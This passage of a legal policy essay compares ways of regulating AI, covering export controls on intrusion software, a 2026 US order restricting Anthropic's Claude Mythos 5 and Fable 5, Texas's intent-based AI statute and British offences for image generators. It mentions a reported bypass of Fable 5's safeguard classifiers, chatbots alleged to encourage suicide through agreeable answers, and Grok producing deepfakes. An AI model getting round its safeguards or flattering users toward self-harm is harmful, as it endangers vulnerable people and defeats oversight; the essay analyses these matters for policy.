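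The United States went back to the other Wassenaar members instead of amending its proposal, and in December 2017 the members published three changes. They narrowed the hardware and software entries to "command and control" products, which operators use to direct intrusion software on other people's machines. They also excluded technology exchanged to disclose a vulnerability or respond to an attack, and products that only deliver basic software updates.

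The bureau adopted the revised controls in October 2021, and they took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement. They came with a new licence exception for Authorized Cybersecurity Exports, or ACE. According to eCFR's *§ 740.22 Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)*, companies may export the controlled tools to most destinations without applying for a licence, but the exception has limits:

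- It does not cover the most heavily restricted destinations, such as Iran and Cuba.
- It excludes most government customers in a longer list of countries that includes China and Russia.
- In some of those countries it also excludes private customers, apart from banks, insurers, medical institutions and US subsidiaries, unless the purpose is to disclose a vulnerability or respond to an attack.
- It never applies if the exporter knows or has "reason to know" that the tool will affect information or computer systems without the owner's permission.

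The last condition depends on whether the owner gave permission, which is also what separates testers from intruders. Several companies asked what "reason to know" meant. In the US wiretapping statute the phrase is close to negligence, but the bureau replied in the Federal Register (2022) that here it means the same as "knowledge". An exporter who was careless but had no real suspicion would therefore probably keep the exception.

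The exporter still has to find out who the customer is. One commenter warned that the limit on people acting for foreign governments would discourage work with "bug bounty hunters", independent researchers whom companies pay to report flaws, because a company would have to check each researcher's government ties before talking to them. The bureau accepted that exporters would sometimes have to check, but thought the rule was narrow enough not to harm legitimate work. It received only 12 comments on the 2021 text, which suggests that the changes had dealt with most of the earlier objections.

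In 2022 the bureau also closed a loophole that remained despite the many revisions to the definition. An exporter could have added encryption to a hacking tool, which would have made it an encryption item and moved it to a different licence exception with no condition about misuse. According to the Federal Register, the bureau added the same condition to that exception, which made the exporter's knowledge matter there too.

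### The same choices for AI models

A numerical limit on AI models would need a revision date and an agency that can check the industry's forecasts. The computer limits had a revision procedure, but the reports meant to justify each change lacked the analysis Congress had asked for. As with computer clusters, a limit on each model would not count the extra ability that users gain by connecting several models or giving one model better tools.

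Drafters who preferred a functional definition could avoid several years of argument by copying the 2017 exclusions from the start. But those exclusions work because sending exploit code to a software company is a separate transaction with its own purpose. Defenders and attackers would obtain the same AI model, so an exclusion for defenders would have to depend on who the customer is.

The 1997 shipments show how hard that is to establish, even when the seller of an expensive machine has a named buyer and a delivery address. Someone who posts weights publicly has neither, and the exclusion for published material would usually cover the weights anyway. The government could add a third exception to that exclusion, but it would then face the same constitutional challenge that Bernstein and Junger brought over encryption.

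## The US export order on Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5

The US government first tried to control AI models with a general rule, the AI Diffusion Rule, which the outgoing Biden administration published in January 2025. The rule added entry 4E091 to the Commerce Control List, which placed a model's weights under export controls if training had taken more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, ten times the figure at which the EU presumes systemic risk. It used training compute as a proxy for capability, much as key length had once been used as a proxy for the strength of an encryption program.

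The entry covered only closed models, whose developers do not release the weights. An essay in Just Security connects this to the backlash against SB 1047, a California AI safety bill. The exemption for open models also followed the older treatment of published software, under which posting a file for everyone is less restricted than sending it to one foreign customer.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, which it said would have "stifled American innovation". The compute limit had lasted four months, too short to show whether it singled out the right models. When the Commerce Department wanted to restrict a model a year later, the control list had no entry for AI models.

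### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable 5 had strong safeguards so that the public could use it. These included classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests that look dangerous. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners doing defensive security work.

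At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. It required the company, until further notice, to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report. The order covered people living in the United States who were neither citizens nor lawful permanent residents, including some Anthropic employees.

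Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) by Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented an Anthropic customer in a suit over the order. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. American customers lost access even though the order did not restrict them. Britain's AI Security Institute, which had been testing the models, also lost access.

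Lutnick's letter did not describe the security concern. The same day, Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it understood the government had learned of a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic later traced the concern to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got the model to find flaws in software.

Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and produced only minor findings. It said other public models, some much weaker, could do the same things, and that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats the safeguards across a wide range of tasks. It argued that if regulators recalled a model for every narrow jailbreak, no leading developer could release anything new. Anthropic ran the comparison itself and had a large stake in the result, but it named the models it used, so others with the report could repeat the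 tests. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company.

The government's version became public through David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes him as saying that a trusted partner of both sides had demonstrated a serious bypass, and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. The two accounts differ on the facts and on how to measure the danger. Anthropic considered what the reported method added to tools people already had, while Sacks was concerned that the filter had failed at all. Fable 5 is the same model as Mythos 5 with filters added, and Anthropic itself calls that model better than any other at finding and exploiting software flaws.

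On 26 June, Lutnick wrote again, allowing Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to the organisations listed in an annex, to their foreign employees and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Fable 5 remained restricted, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". The version with fewer safeguards therefore came back first, which makes sense if the main worry was who would be using the model, since the department could name every recipient of Mythos 5 but almost none of Fable 5's.

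On 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, citing a new evaluation of the risk that the wrong people would get hold of them. Access returned on 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked the reported method in over 99 percent of cases but also refused more harmless coding requests. It had also promised the government earlier access to future models, a team for joint research and computing power for official tests. Nobody outside the talks can tell how much the classifier and the promises each influenced the decision.

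### A letter in place of a rule

Lutnick used the Bureau of Industry and Security's power to notify a single company that an export needs a licence, through a private notice that lawyers call an "is informed" letter. Such a letter takes effect at once, without the public comment period that normally precedes a regulation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says the Commerce Department has used these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular buyers in China, often before publishing a broader rule. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) mentions letters to the chipmaker Nvidia as recently as 2025.

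Lutnick cited two legal grounds. Section 744.22(b) of the regulations lets the bureau require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will go to military intelligence in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. A statute, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), lets the department set interim controls on emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* reports that the department had never before used that power against an AI model on the market.

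As written, section 744.22 is a use-based trigger, because it depends on who will receive an item and for what purpose. Lutnick's order was much wider, since a Canadian lawyer drafting a contract needed a licence just as a Russian intelligence officer did. The letter did not identify any military-intelligence use that the models made possible. In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking skills gave the department some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but the firm knows of no precedent for requiring a licence for every foreign person on that basis.

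The order named two products, so it was not a capability-based trigger either, though the government's concern was about capability. A capability-based rule would have covered every model with a specified skill. Rozenshtein reported that the government had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking skills, which made it hard to say what distinguished Anthropic's. Some observers suspected a political motive, because the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year and the two sides were in court over it. That suspicion is hard to test without a published standard, which is a fair objection to this kind of control.

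For any other developer, all that mattered was whether it had received a letter. A company could measure its training compute against 4E091, but it could not test its model against the order beforehand. However, the department acted within three days of release, while a general rule on AI and hacking would probably have taken years, as the rule on intrusion software did.

As a middle course, Mayer Brown suggests that once officials know which technical features worry them, they could publish a control in 0Y521, a holding category on the control list for items that have no entry yet. Anthropic has proposed a scale for judging how serious a jailbreak is, which could help with the definition. It would score how far the method takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort an attack still needs, and how easily someone could find the method. Officials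 who adopted the first criterion would have to keep checking what other developers' models can do.

### Is using a model an export?

A user of a hosted model sends a prompt and receives an answer, but not the model's weights. Commerce had to treat that exchange as an export, or as a "release" of technology to a foreign person inside the United States, which counts as an export to that person's home country. Lawyers disagree about whether the user receives anything the regulations control and, if so, what.

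| What the government controls | Whom it would affect | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Anyone sent a copy, and foreign employees who work with the weights | Ordinary users never receive them |
| Particular answers | Users who obtain controlled technical information | Lutnick's letter named no answers and no controlled items |
| Any use of the model | Every foreign user | The bureau had long said that remote use of software is not an export |

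Rozenshtein thinks model weights fit the regulations best. But a control limited to weights would not restrict customers, and it could bar foreign engineers whom Anthropic needed to repair the safeguards.

The government's claim over mere use is much weaker. The bureau said in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software on someone else's computers, without receiving technology or source code, is not an export. Companies have relied on those opinions since, and the opinions were still on the bureau's website at the end of June 2026. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that in a 2016 rule the bureau said theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the bureau power over remote use. Its supporters presumably thought the bureau lacked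 that power, though a court would not have to agree.

The department could answer that customers can copy much of the model through distillation, which means putting a huge number of questions to it and training another model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of doing this to its models. The Harvard Law Review essay responds with a comparison to ordinary programs. A skilled person can partly reconstruct source code from the object code that a computer runs, yet the regulations do not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as an export. The comparison works well for users inside the country but less well for users abroad, because sending object code out of the country can be an export. For users abroad, Anthropic's better argument is that no part of the model leaves its servers.

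Under a different theory, a model's answers can themselves be controlled exports. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item, and it makes no difference whether a person or a machine wrote it. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that some answers already meet this definition, and that the company hosting the model is the exporter. Civil penalties under the export rules do not depend on fault, so a user's trickery would not automatically excuse the host.

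The article's evidence comes from the Law Reform Institute, which asked models from four leading US developers plain questions about military equipment. In at least one category of equipment, every model gave information that would probably fall under the State Department's arms controls. Nobody tested the answers by building anything, and the arms rules are separate from the ones Lutnick used. Still, the experiment makes it hard to claim that a chatbot's answers can never fall under export controls.

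Published information is normally exempt, and much of what a model writes repeats public sources. The same article argues that the exemption will not always apply, because a model can combine scattered facts into guidance that appears in no published source, and an answer written for one user is not available to the public. Those points are persuasive, but a host would then have to classify each answer and know each reader's nationality, a check that Anthropic could not do in June.

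The theory about answers also doesn't fit Lutnick's order, which restricted the models without saying which answers were controlled or which listed items those answers would help someone build. The theory might have worked for exploit code, since the control list already covers technology for developing intrusion software. But the 2017 exclusion for reporting vulnerabilities and responding to attacks would have covered some of those answers, and the department would have had to separate them out.

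According to the Harvard Law Review essay, Anthropic had another plausible defence, that the model itself counted as published software. This seems to be its weakest argument, because the exemption is for software that people can get and pass on, and nobody could obtain a copy of Fable 5, although anyone could use it. A company that posts its weights has a much better claim to the exemption than one that hosts its model and can still cut off a customer.

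### No court decided

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer in San Jose, California, sued on 23 June in the federal court in Washington, D.C., to have the order set aside. The company makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers that runs on Anthropic's models, and some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada. It called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" (The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026)). According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), it mainly argued that the order went beyond what Congress had authorised. It also argued that a model and its answers are informational materials, which Congress has protected from the President's emergency economic powers.

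Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) reports that Legion dropped the suit once access returned. The order ended so quickly that no judge ruled on whether using a model is an export. The same could easily happen next time. A company that depends on the government's goodwill has a strong reason to negotiate, and its customers lose their reason to sue when the talks succeed.

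Four House members from both parties, Sam Liccardo, Jay Obernolte, Scott Franklin and Ted Lieu, also asked Lutnick about the order in a letter on 18 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked what evidence supported the finding about military intelligence, whether officials had tested rival models against the same standard, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted. They also pointed out that section 4817 requires interagency consultation and public notice before the department identifies an emerging technology, and asked whether it had done either.

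Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House hearing in July that no interagency review had taken place. He said none was required, because "is informed" letters do not go through the review that the State, Defense and Energy departments give licence applications. This explains the letter under section 744.22 but does not answer the members' point about section 4817, which has its own consultation requirement. S&P Global (2026) reports that Kessler also denied that a telephone call had prompted the order, and said the government assesses the risks of leading models itself.

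Kessler spoke more openly about the effect on other companies. An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary scheme under which developers can show the government a model up to 30 days before release. Asked how officials could make the next laboratory take part, Kessler said companies now knew that the bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread. His answer makes it difficult to call the scheme purely voluntary. OpenAI had already released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners on 26 June.

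### Weights that are already public

An order like this depends on a company that can switch the model off. On 13 June, the day after Lutnick's letter, the Chinese developer Z.ai published the weights of its GLM-5.2 model under a licence that lets anyone use and modify it. Z.ai must have prepared the release before anyone knew about the order, although Lawfare called it the market's reply. Z.ai cannot switch off a downloaded copy. The US regulations would usually not apply to the files either, because the files count as published and section 744.22 covers only items subject to the regulations.

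Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models if the government applies them at the right chokepoints, the places where a few companies control something users need. For an unpublished model, the obvious chokepoint is the developer. The government could send a letter while the company still holds the only copies, though it would have to deal with the exclusion for published software and a possible First Amendment challenge.

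After publication, regulators can still restrict what people need to run a large model, such as advanced chips, which already require licences for export to China, and cloud hosting. Such controls would slow down an organisation that wanted to run the biggest models for thousands of users, but would do little about a small model on a laptop. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) describes the Chinese strategy as giving the weights away and selling the services around them, which would leave regulators with companies to restrict even when the files are free.

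On 24 July, Uren (2026) wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that the American government was certain to add some Chinese technology companies to the Entity List, its public list of organisations that need a licence to receive American goods. A listing would make it harder for a developer to buy American technology for its next model, but would not remove its current model from anyone's computer. Export rules were also not written to stop Americans from downloading Chinese models, because that is importing software. China was meanwhile considering its own export restrictions on technology, including open-weight models.

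## Texas: liability for intent alone

Texas already had a general AI statute when the Commerce Department restricted Claude by letter. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (TRAIGA) took effect on 1 January 2026. For private companies, it consists mainly of a few bans, nearly all of which depend on what the company intended. The original bill was very different, with duties of care and a ban on some systems because of what they could do.

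### From capability to intent

Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican in the Texas House of Representatives, sponsored every version. His *Texas Responsible AI Governance Act*, a draft from autumn 2024, and his *H.B. No. 1709*, filed that December, dealt mainly with "high-risk" systems, which weigh heavily in decisions about things like jobs, loans, housing or medical care. Companies that developed, distributed or deployed such a system would have had to take reasonable care to protect consumers from foreseeable discrimination. Deployers, the companies that put a system to use, would also have had to write regular impact assessments.

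Both versions also based some liability on capability, banning the development or deployment of any system "capable of producing" child sexual abuse images or the sexual deepfakes that Texas law forbids. Many general image models could produce such images without their safeguards. Meyer (2025), in *Texas legislature to consider tough AI bill*, reported critics' fears that the bill could outlaw models like OpenAI's GPT-4o. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who largely supported the bill, thought this ban raised free-speech concerns.

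The exemptions made the ban odder still, because it would have fallen mostly on large companies with general-purpose models. Both versions exempted small businesses, which probably include most sellers of apps that undress people in photos. The December bill also exempted open-source developers, but only if they disclosed enough about their training data for an expert to build something equivalent, which few developers of open-weight models do.

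Free-market groups and industry pressed hardest for a change. Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that Alphabet and Microsoft help fund, objected that existing discrimination laws already applied to AI. Dean Ball, then at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, predicted that companies would constantly rewrite compliance documents because developers modify leading models almost monthly. The new Trump administration's hands-off approach to AI gave these criticisms more weight, according to Pluribus News' *Capriglione introduces overhauled AI bill in Texas*.

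Capriglione defended the bill in February 2025 and replaced it in March with *H.B. No. 149*, which dropped the duties of care, the impact assessments and the word "capable", and introduced the phrase "sole intent". The new bill also dropped the exemption for small businesses, so it covered more sellers but required much more proof against each. The legislature passed a revised version on 31 May, and Governor Greg Abbott signed it on 22 June, according to Greenberg Traurig's *TRAIGA* (2025).

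### Four ways of writing intent

The bans are in chapter 552 of the state's Business and Commerce Code (Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection*), and their wording on intent varies.

| Section | What it bans | Wording on intent |
|---|---|---|
| 552.057, first limb | Developing or distributing a system to make child sexual abuse images or unlawful deepfakes | "with the sole intent" |
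| 552.057, second limb | Developing or distributing a chatbot that describes sexual conduct while posing as a child | "intentionally develop or distribute" |
| 552.052 | Developing or deploying a system to encourage self-harm, violence or crime | "intentionally aims" |
| 552.056 | Developing or deploying a system to discriminate unlawfully | "with the intent to unlawfully discriminate" |

Section 552.052 applies only when a developer or deployer aims at a prohibited result, though that need not be its only aim. Suppose a companion chatbot encourages a user's suicidal plans because its training rewarded agreeable answers. The company has not violated the section, even if it knew of the danger, because it did not aim to encourage suicide.

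Under section 552.056, disparate impact is not enough "by itself" to prove intent. If a screening tool rejects far more older applicants than younger ones, for example, the attorney general can use the figures but also needs other evidence, such as an email in which a manager asked for younger staff.

The prohibition on chatbots that pose as children could be the strictest of the four, depending on what "intentionally" covers. If it covers only the act of distributing, anyone who deliberately publishes a general chatbot that will pose as a child on request breaks the law, which is close to liability for capability. If it also covers the chatbot's behaviour, the distributor must have intended the chatbot to pose as a child. A court would probably prefer the second reading, because the chapter forbids any interpretation that burdens free speech. On either reading, the distributor's other purposes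 are irrelevant.

### A seller with two markets

A violation of the first part of section 552.057 is much harder to prove. Suppose a seller offers a face-swapping model for $30 a month. Of his 1,000 subscribers, 990 use it to put real women's faces into pornography without their consent, and he knows this. The other ten work for film studios and use it to put actors' faces on stunt doubles.

The seller can admit that he wanted the pornographers' business and still defeat the claim by arguing, with his invoices as evidence, that he wanted the studios' business too. "Sole" means only, so a second genuine purpose is enough, even if it accounts for one percent of his income.

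To win, the attorney general would have to show that the second purpose was a pretence. That is possible if the seller never contacted a studio, or told a friend that the page about films was there to fool the police. The claim would also be stronger if the seller had trained another version on pornography, because a court could treat that version as a separate system. But a seller with a few honest customers and no incriminating messages would probably escape liability.

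A seller might even argue that his only intent was to make money. In *Posters 'N' Things* the US Supreme Court declined to require purpose, partly because a seller's purpose is to sell. Texas judges would probably reject the argument, since it would excuse every commercial seller, but the statute's wording leaves room for it.

The ten studios would help him much less under the "primarily designed" test in US copyright law, or under the British test of what a reasonable person would think the tool was for. The March bill contained a hint of such a test. It told courts to consider marketing materials and terms of use when judging a system's "primary purpose or function", which was hard to reconcile with "sole intent" in the sentence before. The enacted version omits that sentence. The attorney general can presumably still use advertisements to prove intent, as the film studios did in *Grokster*,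 but cannot cite wording that suggests the main purpose is what counts.

### What the enforcement rules do to proof

The Act creates civil penalties but no crimes, so the attorney general presumably has to prove intent only to the ordinary civil standard of "more likely than not". Most of the other rules favour the defendant.

Under the final Act, only the attorney general can sue over the bans. The 2024 draft would have let consumers seek a court order against a developer who broke them. A woman whose face appears in a fake nude therefore has no claim under the Act against the seller of the model. She may have a claim against the person who posted the picture, because Texas passed several deepfake laws in the same session (listed in MultiState's *Scaled Back AI Governance Bill Sent to Texas Governor*, 2025).

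An investigation can begin with a single complaint on the attorney general's website. The office may then demand a description of the system's purpose and intended use, its training data, its outputs, its known limitations and its safeguards. Most of this is a high-level account written by the company. But the office can also request other documents it reasonably needs, which might include private messages that would prove a sole purpose. Ferraro and Saber (2025), in *Texas Just Created A New Model for State AI Regulation*, advise companies to record the intended purposes of their systems as protection against such claims, though a dishonest seller can do the same.

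If the attorney general finds a violation, the company has 60 days to cure it, submit a written statement with supporting documents, and change its policies. If it does, the state cannot sue. It is unclear how a company would cure an intention. The face-swapping seller might delete his pornographic advertisements and offer the tool to studios instead, and he would keep what he had earned. Someone who had published the weights could only take the files down.

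The presumption of reasonable care looks like a leftover from the December bill, in which companies earned it by carrying out their duties. A court must now presume, unless the state shows otherwise, that any defendant used reasonable care "as required under this chapter", but nothing in the chapter requires reasonable care. The presumption hardly matters, because carelessness alone does not violate a ban on intentional conduct, and a company can violate the ban despite being careful.

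The Act also rules out liability if "another person uses" the system in a prohibited way. Use by others therefore cannot trigger liability, which fully protects the developer of a general-purpose model against claims based only on what downloaders do. Read literally, the rule goes too far, because a seller who built a model solely to make unlawful deepfakes would become immune as soon as a customer made one. A court would probably read it to mean that another person's misuse is not enough to make the defendant liable.

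A defendant also escapes liability by discovering the violation in certain ways, including through user feedback, testing (such as red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave) or following state guidelines. An internal review also counts if the company substantially complies with a recognised risk framework, such as the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US standards agency. The March bill also required the company to have cured the problem, but the final text mentions only discovery. The rule is useful because it removes a reason not to test, since test results could otherwise become evidence against the company. But the ban depends on whether the developer intended the model to make abuse images, and tests can show only that it does.

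Texas cannot collect a civil penalty over a system that nobody has deployed. Earlier versions of the bill defined "deploy" as putting into effect or commercialising, but the Act does not define it. Someone who posts weights for free and never runs the model could argue that they distributed it without deploying it, although the attorney general could still seek an injunction.

Penalties are $10,000 to $12,000 for each curable violation, $80,000 to $200,000 for each violation that a court finds uncurable, and $2,000 to $40,000 a day for a continuing violation. If the attorney general recommends it, state agencies can also suspend the licence of a business that a court has found in violation, or fine it up to $100,000.

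### Enforcement so far

*Texas AI Law at 6 Months* (Driscoll, 2026) reports that nobody faced a lawsuit or penalty under the Act in its first six months. Attorney General Ken Paxton has instead relied on older laws, especially the Deceptive Trade Practices Act, a consumer protection statute. *Texas AG Wields Consumer Protection Law Against Tech Cos* (Bracewell and Syed, 2026) explains that, on the state's reading, he only has to show that a company's public claim doesn't match its practice, not that the claim harmed anyone or that anyone relied on it. Such claims are much easier to find than evidence of intent.

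On 23 October 2026 Paxton sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, under the deceptive practices law. The state alleges that ChatGPT encouraged suicides and helped mass shooters while the company marketed it as safe (Smalley, 2026, *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety*). Section 552.052 covers encouragement to suicide and violence, but to use it Paxton would have to prove that OpenAI aimed at those results. The state also wants a court-appointed expert to approve OpenAI's new models, which would be a licensing rule for one company, far stricter than anything in the 2025 Act.

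Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company, let users make deepfake pornography from photos, including photos of children. California's attorney general opened an investigation, but Texas has taken no action. Klibanoff (2026), in *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI*, notes that Musk was funding Paxton's campaign for the US Senate. That connection invites suspicion, and only Paxton, as Texas attorney general, can bring a case under the Act. But the deepfake ban would have been little use against Grok, since a general chatbot has other purposes.

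### Certainty for most, liability for few

The Texas Public Policy Foundation's *TPPF celebrates passage of HB 149* praised the final design for giving companies regulatory certainty and protecting them from expensive lawsuits. Adam Thierer of the libertarian R Street Institute, who had criticised the first bill, called the rewrite a "sensible course correction". Their argument has some force, because a developer knows its own purposes and doesn't have to guess where a regulator will set a threshold. A laboratory that generates deepfakes to train a detector is safe from liability because its purpose is detection. Companies can also test new systems for up to 36 months in a state-run programme that relaxes licensing rules, though the bans still apply there.

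Driscoll adds that the Texas Act has a political advantage. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, particularly those that require bias testing or changes to truthful outputs. The Texas Act requires private companies to do neither.

Critics argue that the law reaches almost nobody. Ferraro and Saber expect it to lead to reviews of many companies but punishment of few. Scott Babwah Brennen of New York University called the rewrite "far more minimalist" than the first bill, and Skadden's *Texas Charts New Path on AI With Landmark Regulation* (2025) points out that much of what the Act bans is illegal even when done without AI.

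The Act's text is also narrower than its sponsor's description. Capriglione told the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that much of the Act was meant to stop businesses from "knowingly deploying" harmful systems (IAPP's *Governor signs Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*). But knowledge is not enough for liability under section 552.057, even for the face-swapping seller, who knows what 990 of his customers are doing.

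## Britain's offences for AI image generators

The seller of a face-swapping tool who could escape the Texas "sole intent" test because of a few honest customers would probably be convicted in Britain. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which became law on 29 April 2026, created two offences of making or supplying image generators, one concerning child sexual abuse images and the other concerning fake intimate images of adults. The two offences are worded similarly but apply under different conditions.

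### Illegal images, legal models

Making, possessing or distributing child abuse images was already a crime in the UK, even if a computer had generated them, but owning or selling a model built to generate them was not. According to the government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, offenders were taking off-the-shelf models, training them on abuse images or on pictures of a particular child, and selling the results for significant profits. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds such images online and gets them removed, found a web page with links to models that could imitate 128 named victims of abuse, whose operator could say that the page contained no pictures.

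The law on fake intimate images of adults also covered the images before the tools used to make them. Sharing such images without consent was already an offence, and the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026* (2026) made creating or requesting one an offence from 6 February 2026. After the scandal over Grok's deepfakes, the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, promised a further law in a letter quoted by the law firm Mills & Reeve, saying it would "target the firms and individuals who design and supply" such tools. Convicting a supplier may prevent far more images than convicting a user, because one supplier can serve thousands of users who work in private.

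### How the offences differ

The 2026 Act adds both offences to the Sexual Offences Act 2003. Section 72 inserts section 46A, on child abuse images, and section 99 inserts section 66I, on intimate images.

| | Section 46A | Section 66I |
|---|---|---|
| Images | Child sexual abuse, including realistic fakes | Fake intimate images of adults |
| Acts | Making, adapting, possessing, supplying or offering a generator | Making, adapting, supplying or offering a generator |
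| What makes the tool unlawful | Somebody made or adapted it for use in creating such images | A reasonable person would think the defendant made or supplied it for that use |
| Main defence, which the accused must prove | They neither knew nor had cause to suspect what it was | They took all reasonable steps to prevent use without consent |
| Maximum sentence | Five years | Three years |
| In force | Not by 25 August 2026 | Since 29 June 2026 |

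Section 46A depends on why somebody made or adapted the tool. English law has used the phrase "made or adapted for use" to define offensive weapons since 1953. A flick knife meets that definition, but an ordinary kitchen knife does not. The 1953 law also covers an ordinary object that its carrier intends to use as a weapon, but section 46A has no equivalent. So a man who keeps an unmodified general model on his laptop, planning to make abuse images with it, does not commit this offence unless he adapts the model for that purpose. If he made an image, he would break the older law against making abuse images.

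A person who possesses or passes on a generator can be guilty whatever their own purpose, unless they prove on the balance of probabilities that they did not know what it was for. Someone who received the generator unasked has a separate defence if they did not keep it for an unreasonable time. People accused of making or adapting a generator cannot use the defence of ignorance, presumably because they would usually know what it was for.

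Liability under section 66I depends on the defendant's own act of making or supplying, judged objectively. The same file could be lawful from one supplier and unlawful from another, like the razor blades in the US paraphernalia case. The basic offence doesn't mention consent, so a tool that makes fake nudes of adult performers who have agreed to it meets the definition, and its supplier must rely on the defence of having taken all reasonable steps. Because the defence requires all such steps, a supplier who could easily have checked that the person in a photo had agreed, but didn't, might lose it. Possession alone is not an offence under section 66I, so somebody who downloads such a tool commits no crime under the section until they pass it on.

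Directors and managers are personally liable for either offence if their company commits it with their consent or connivance. British nationals and companies can be guilty of either offence for acts abroad. The law firm Kingsley Napley explains that, under section 250 of the Act, a company can be criminally liable for any offence that a senior manager commits while acting with its actual or apparent authority.

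The child abuse offence has counterparts in Scotland and Northern Ireland. In England, Wales and Northern Ireland it covers generators of certain drawings and cartoons as well as realistic images, but the Scottish version covers only generators of photographs and images that look like them.

### Applying them to a general model

A company that publishes a general-purpose image model has not made it for creating abuse images, even if its training data happened to include some. According to the government's factsheet, section 46A "will not criminalise AI developers". The section's wording supports that reading, but it does not expressly exempt developers, and the factsheet does not bind a court.

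"Uncensored" copies of general models are harder cases. Somebody has certainly adapted them, but often to remove every restriction, not to produce one kind of image. In polling that accompanied the Internet Watch Foundation's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026), 82 percent of British adults thought the government should ensure that uncensored AI systems are safe by design. Section 46A probably doesn't do that, unless the evidence shows that whoever altered the model meant it to produce abuse images.

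Under section 66I the developer of a general model has less certainty, because the jury may consider "all the circumstances". A photo editor that can undress people, among many other things, is probably not supplied for that use at launch. If the company then advertises the feature, or learns that thousands of people are using it on strangers and does nothing, a reasonable person might conclude that it is now supplied for that use. The company would have to prove what it had done to prevent the misuse. If it hosts the model, it could show that it blocked certain requests, acted on complaints or closed accounts.

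The developer of an open-weight model can do little of this after release, so its defence would have to rest on earlier precautions, such as removing nudity from the training data. The section does not specify whether withholding the weights can itself be a reasonable step. If it can, a developer whose model falls within the offence might have no legally safe way to publish it.

General chatbots face a separate rule. According to Clyde & Co's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026*, the Act makes it an offence to develop or make available chatbots that generate certain prohibited content, and lets ministers make regulations on illegal AI-generated material. On that description, the offence depends on what the chatbot generates, so it is closer to a capability-based trigger than sections 46A and 66I are.

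### Applying them to an add-on file

Many people customise an image model with a small add-on file, often called a LoRA, which adjusts the model's weights when the user loads the two together. The file can't make a picture on its own, but both sections cover it because they include things made for "facilitating the creation" of the images and define a "thing" to include a program, information in electronic form and a service.

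If someone used abuse images to train an add-on, those images are nearly conclusive evidence of its purpose. The purpose of an add-on trained on ordinary photographs of a real person's face is harder to establish, because the same file could put that person in a birthday card or in pornography. The file's name, sample pictures and sales page would matter a great deal under section 66I, and in deciding what its maker intended under section 46A. A customer who combines two innocent add-ons to make abuse images has made a generator, but the people who supplied the add-ons have not.

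The British approach works best for add-ons. An add-on usually has a narrow function, and its seller has to describe that function to attract buyers, so the evidence of purpose is often on the add-on's download page.

### Applying them to a hosting site

Parliament exempted internet services that only carry or temporarily store other people's data. A site that hosts users' files, as Hugging Face does, is also exempt if it did not know a file was a generator when the user uploaded it, and promptly removed the file or blocked access after finding out. This second exemption does not cover files from people who act under the site's authority or control.

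Under section 46A, a supplier who had cause to suspect loses the defence, but a hosting site with the same grounds for suspicion keeps its exemption until it actually knows. This gives sites some reason not to look closely at what users upload. It also protects a site that looks, finds a generator and deletes it. Britain's offence of supplying hacking tools gives hosts no such protection.

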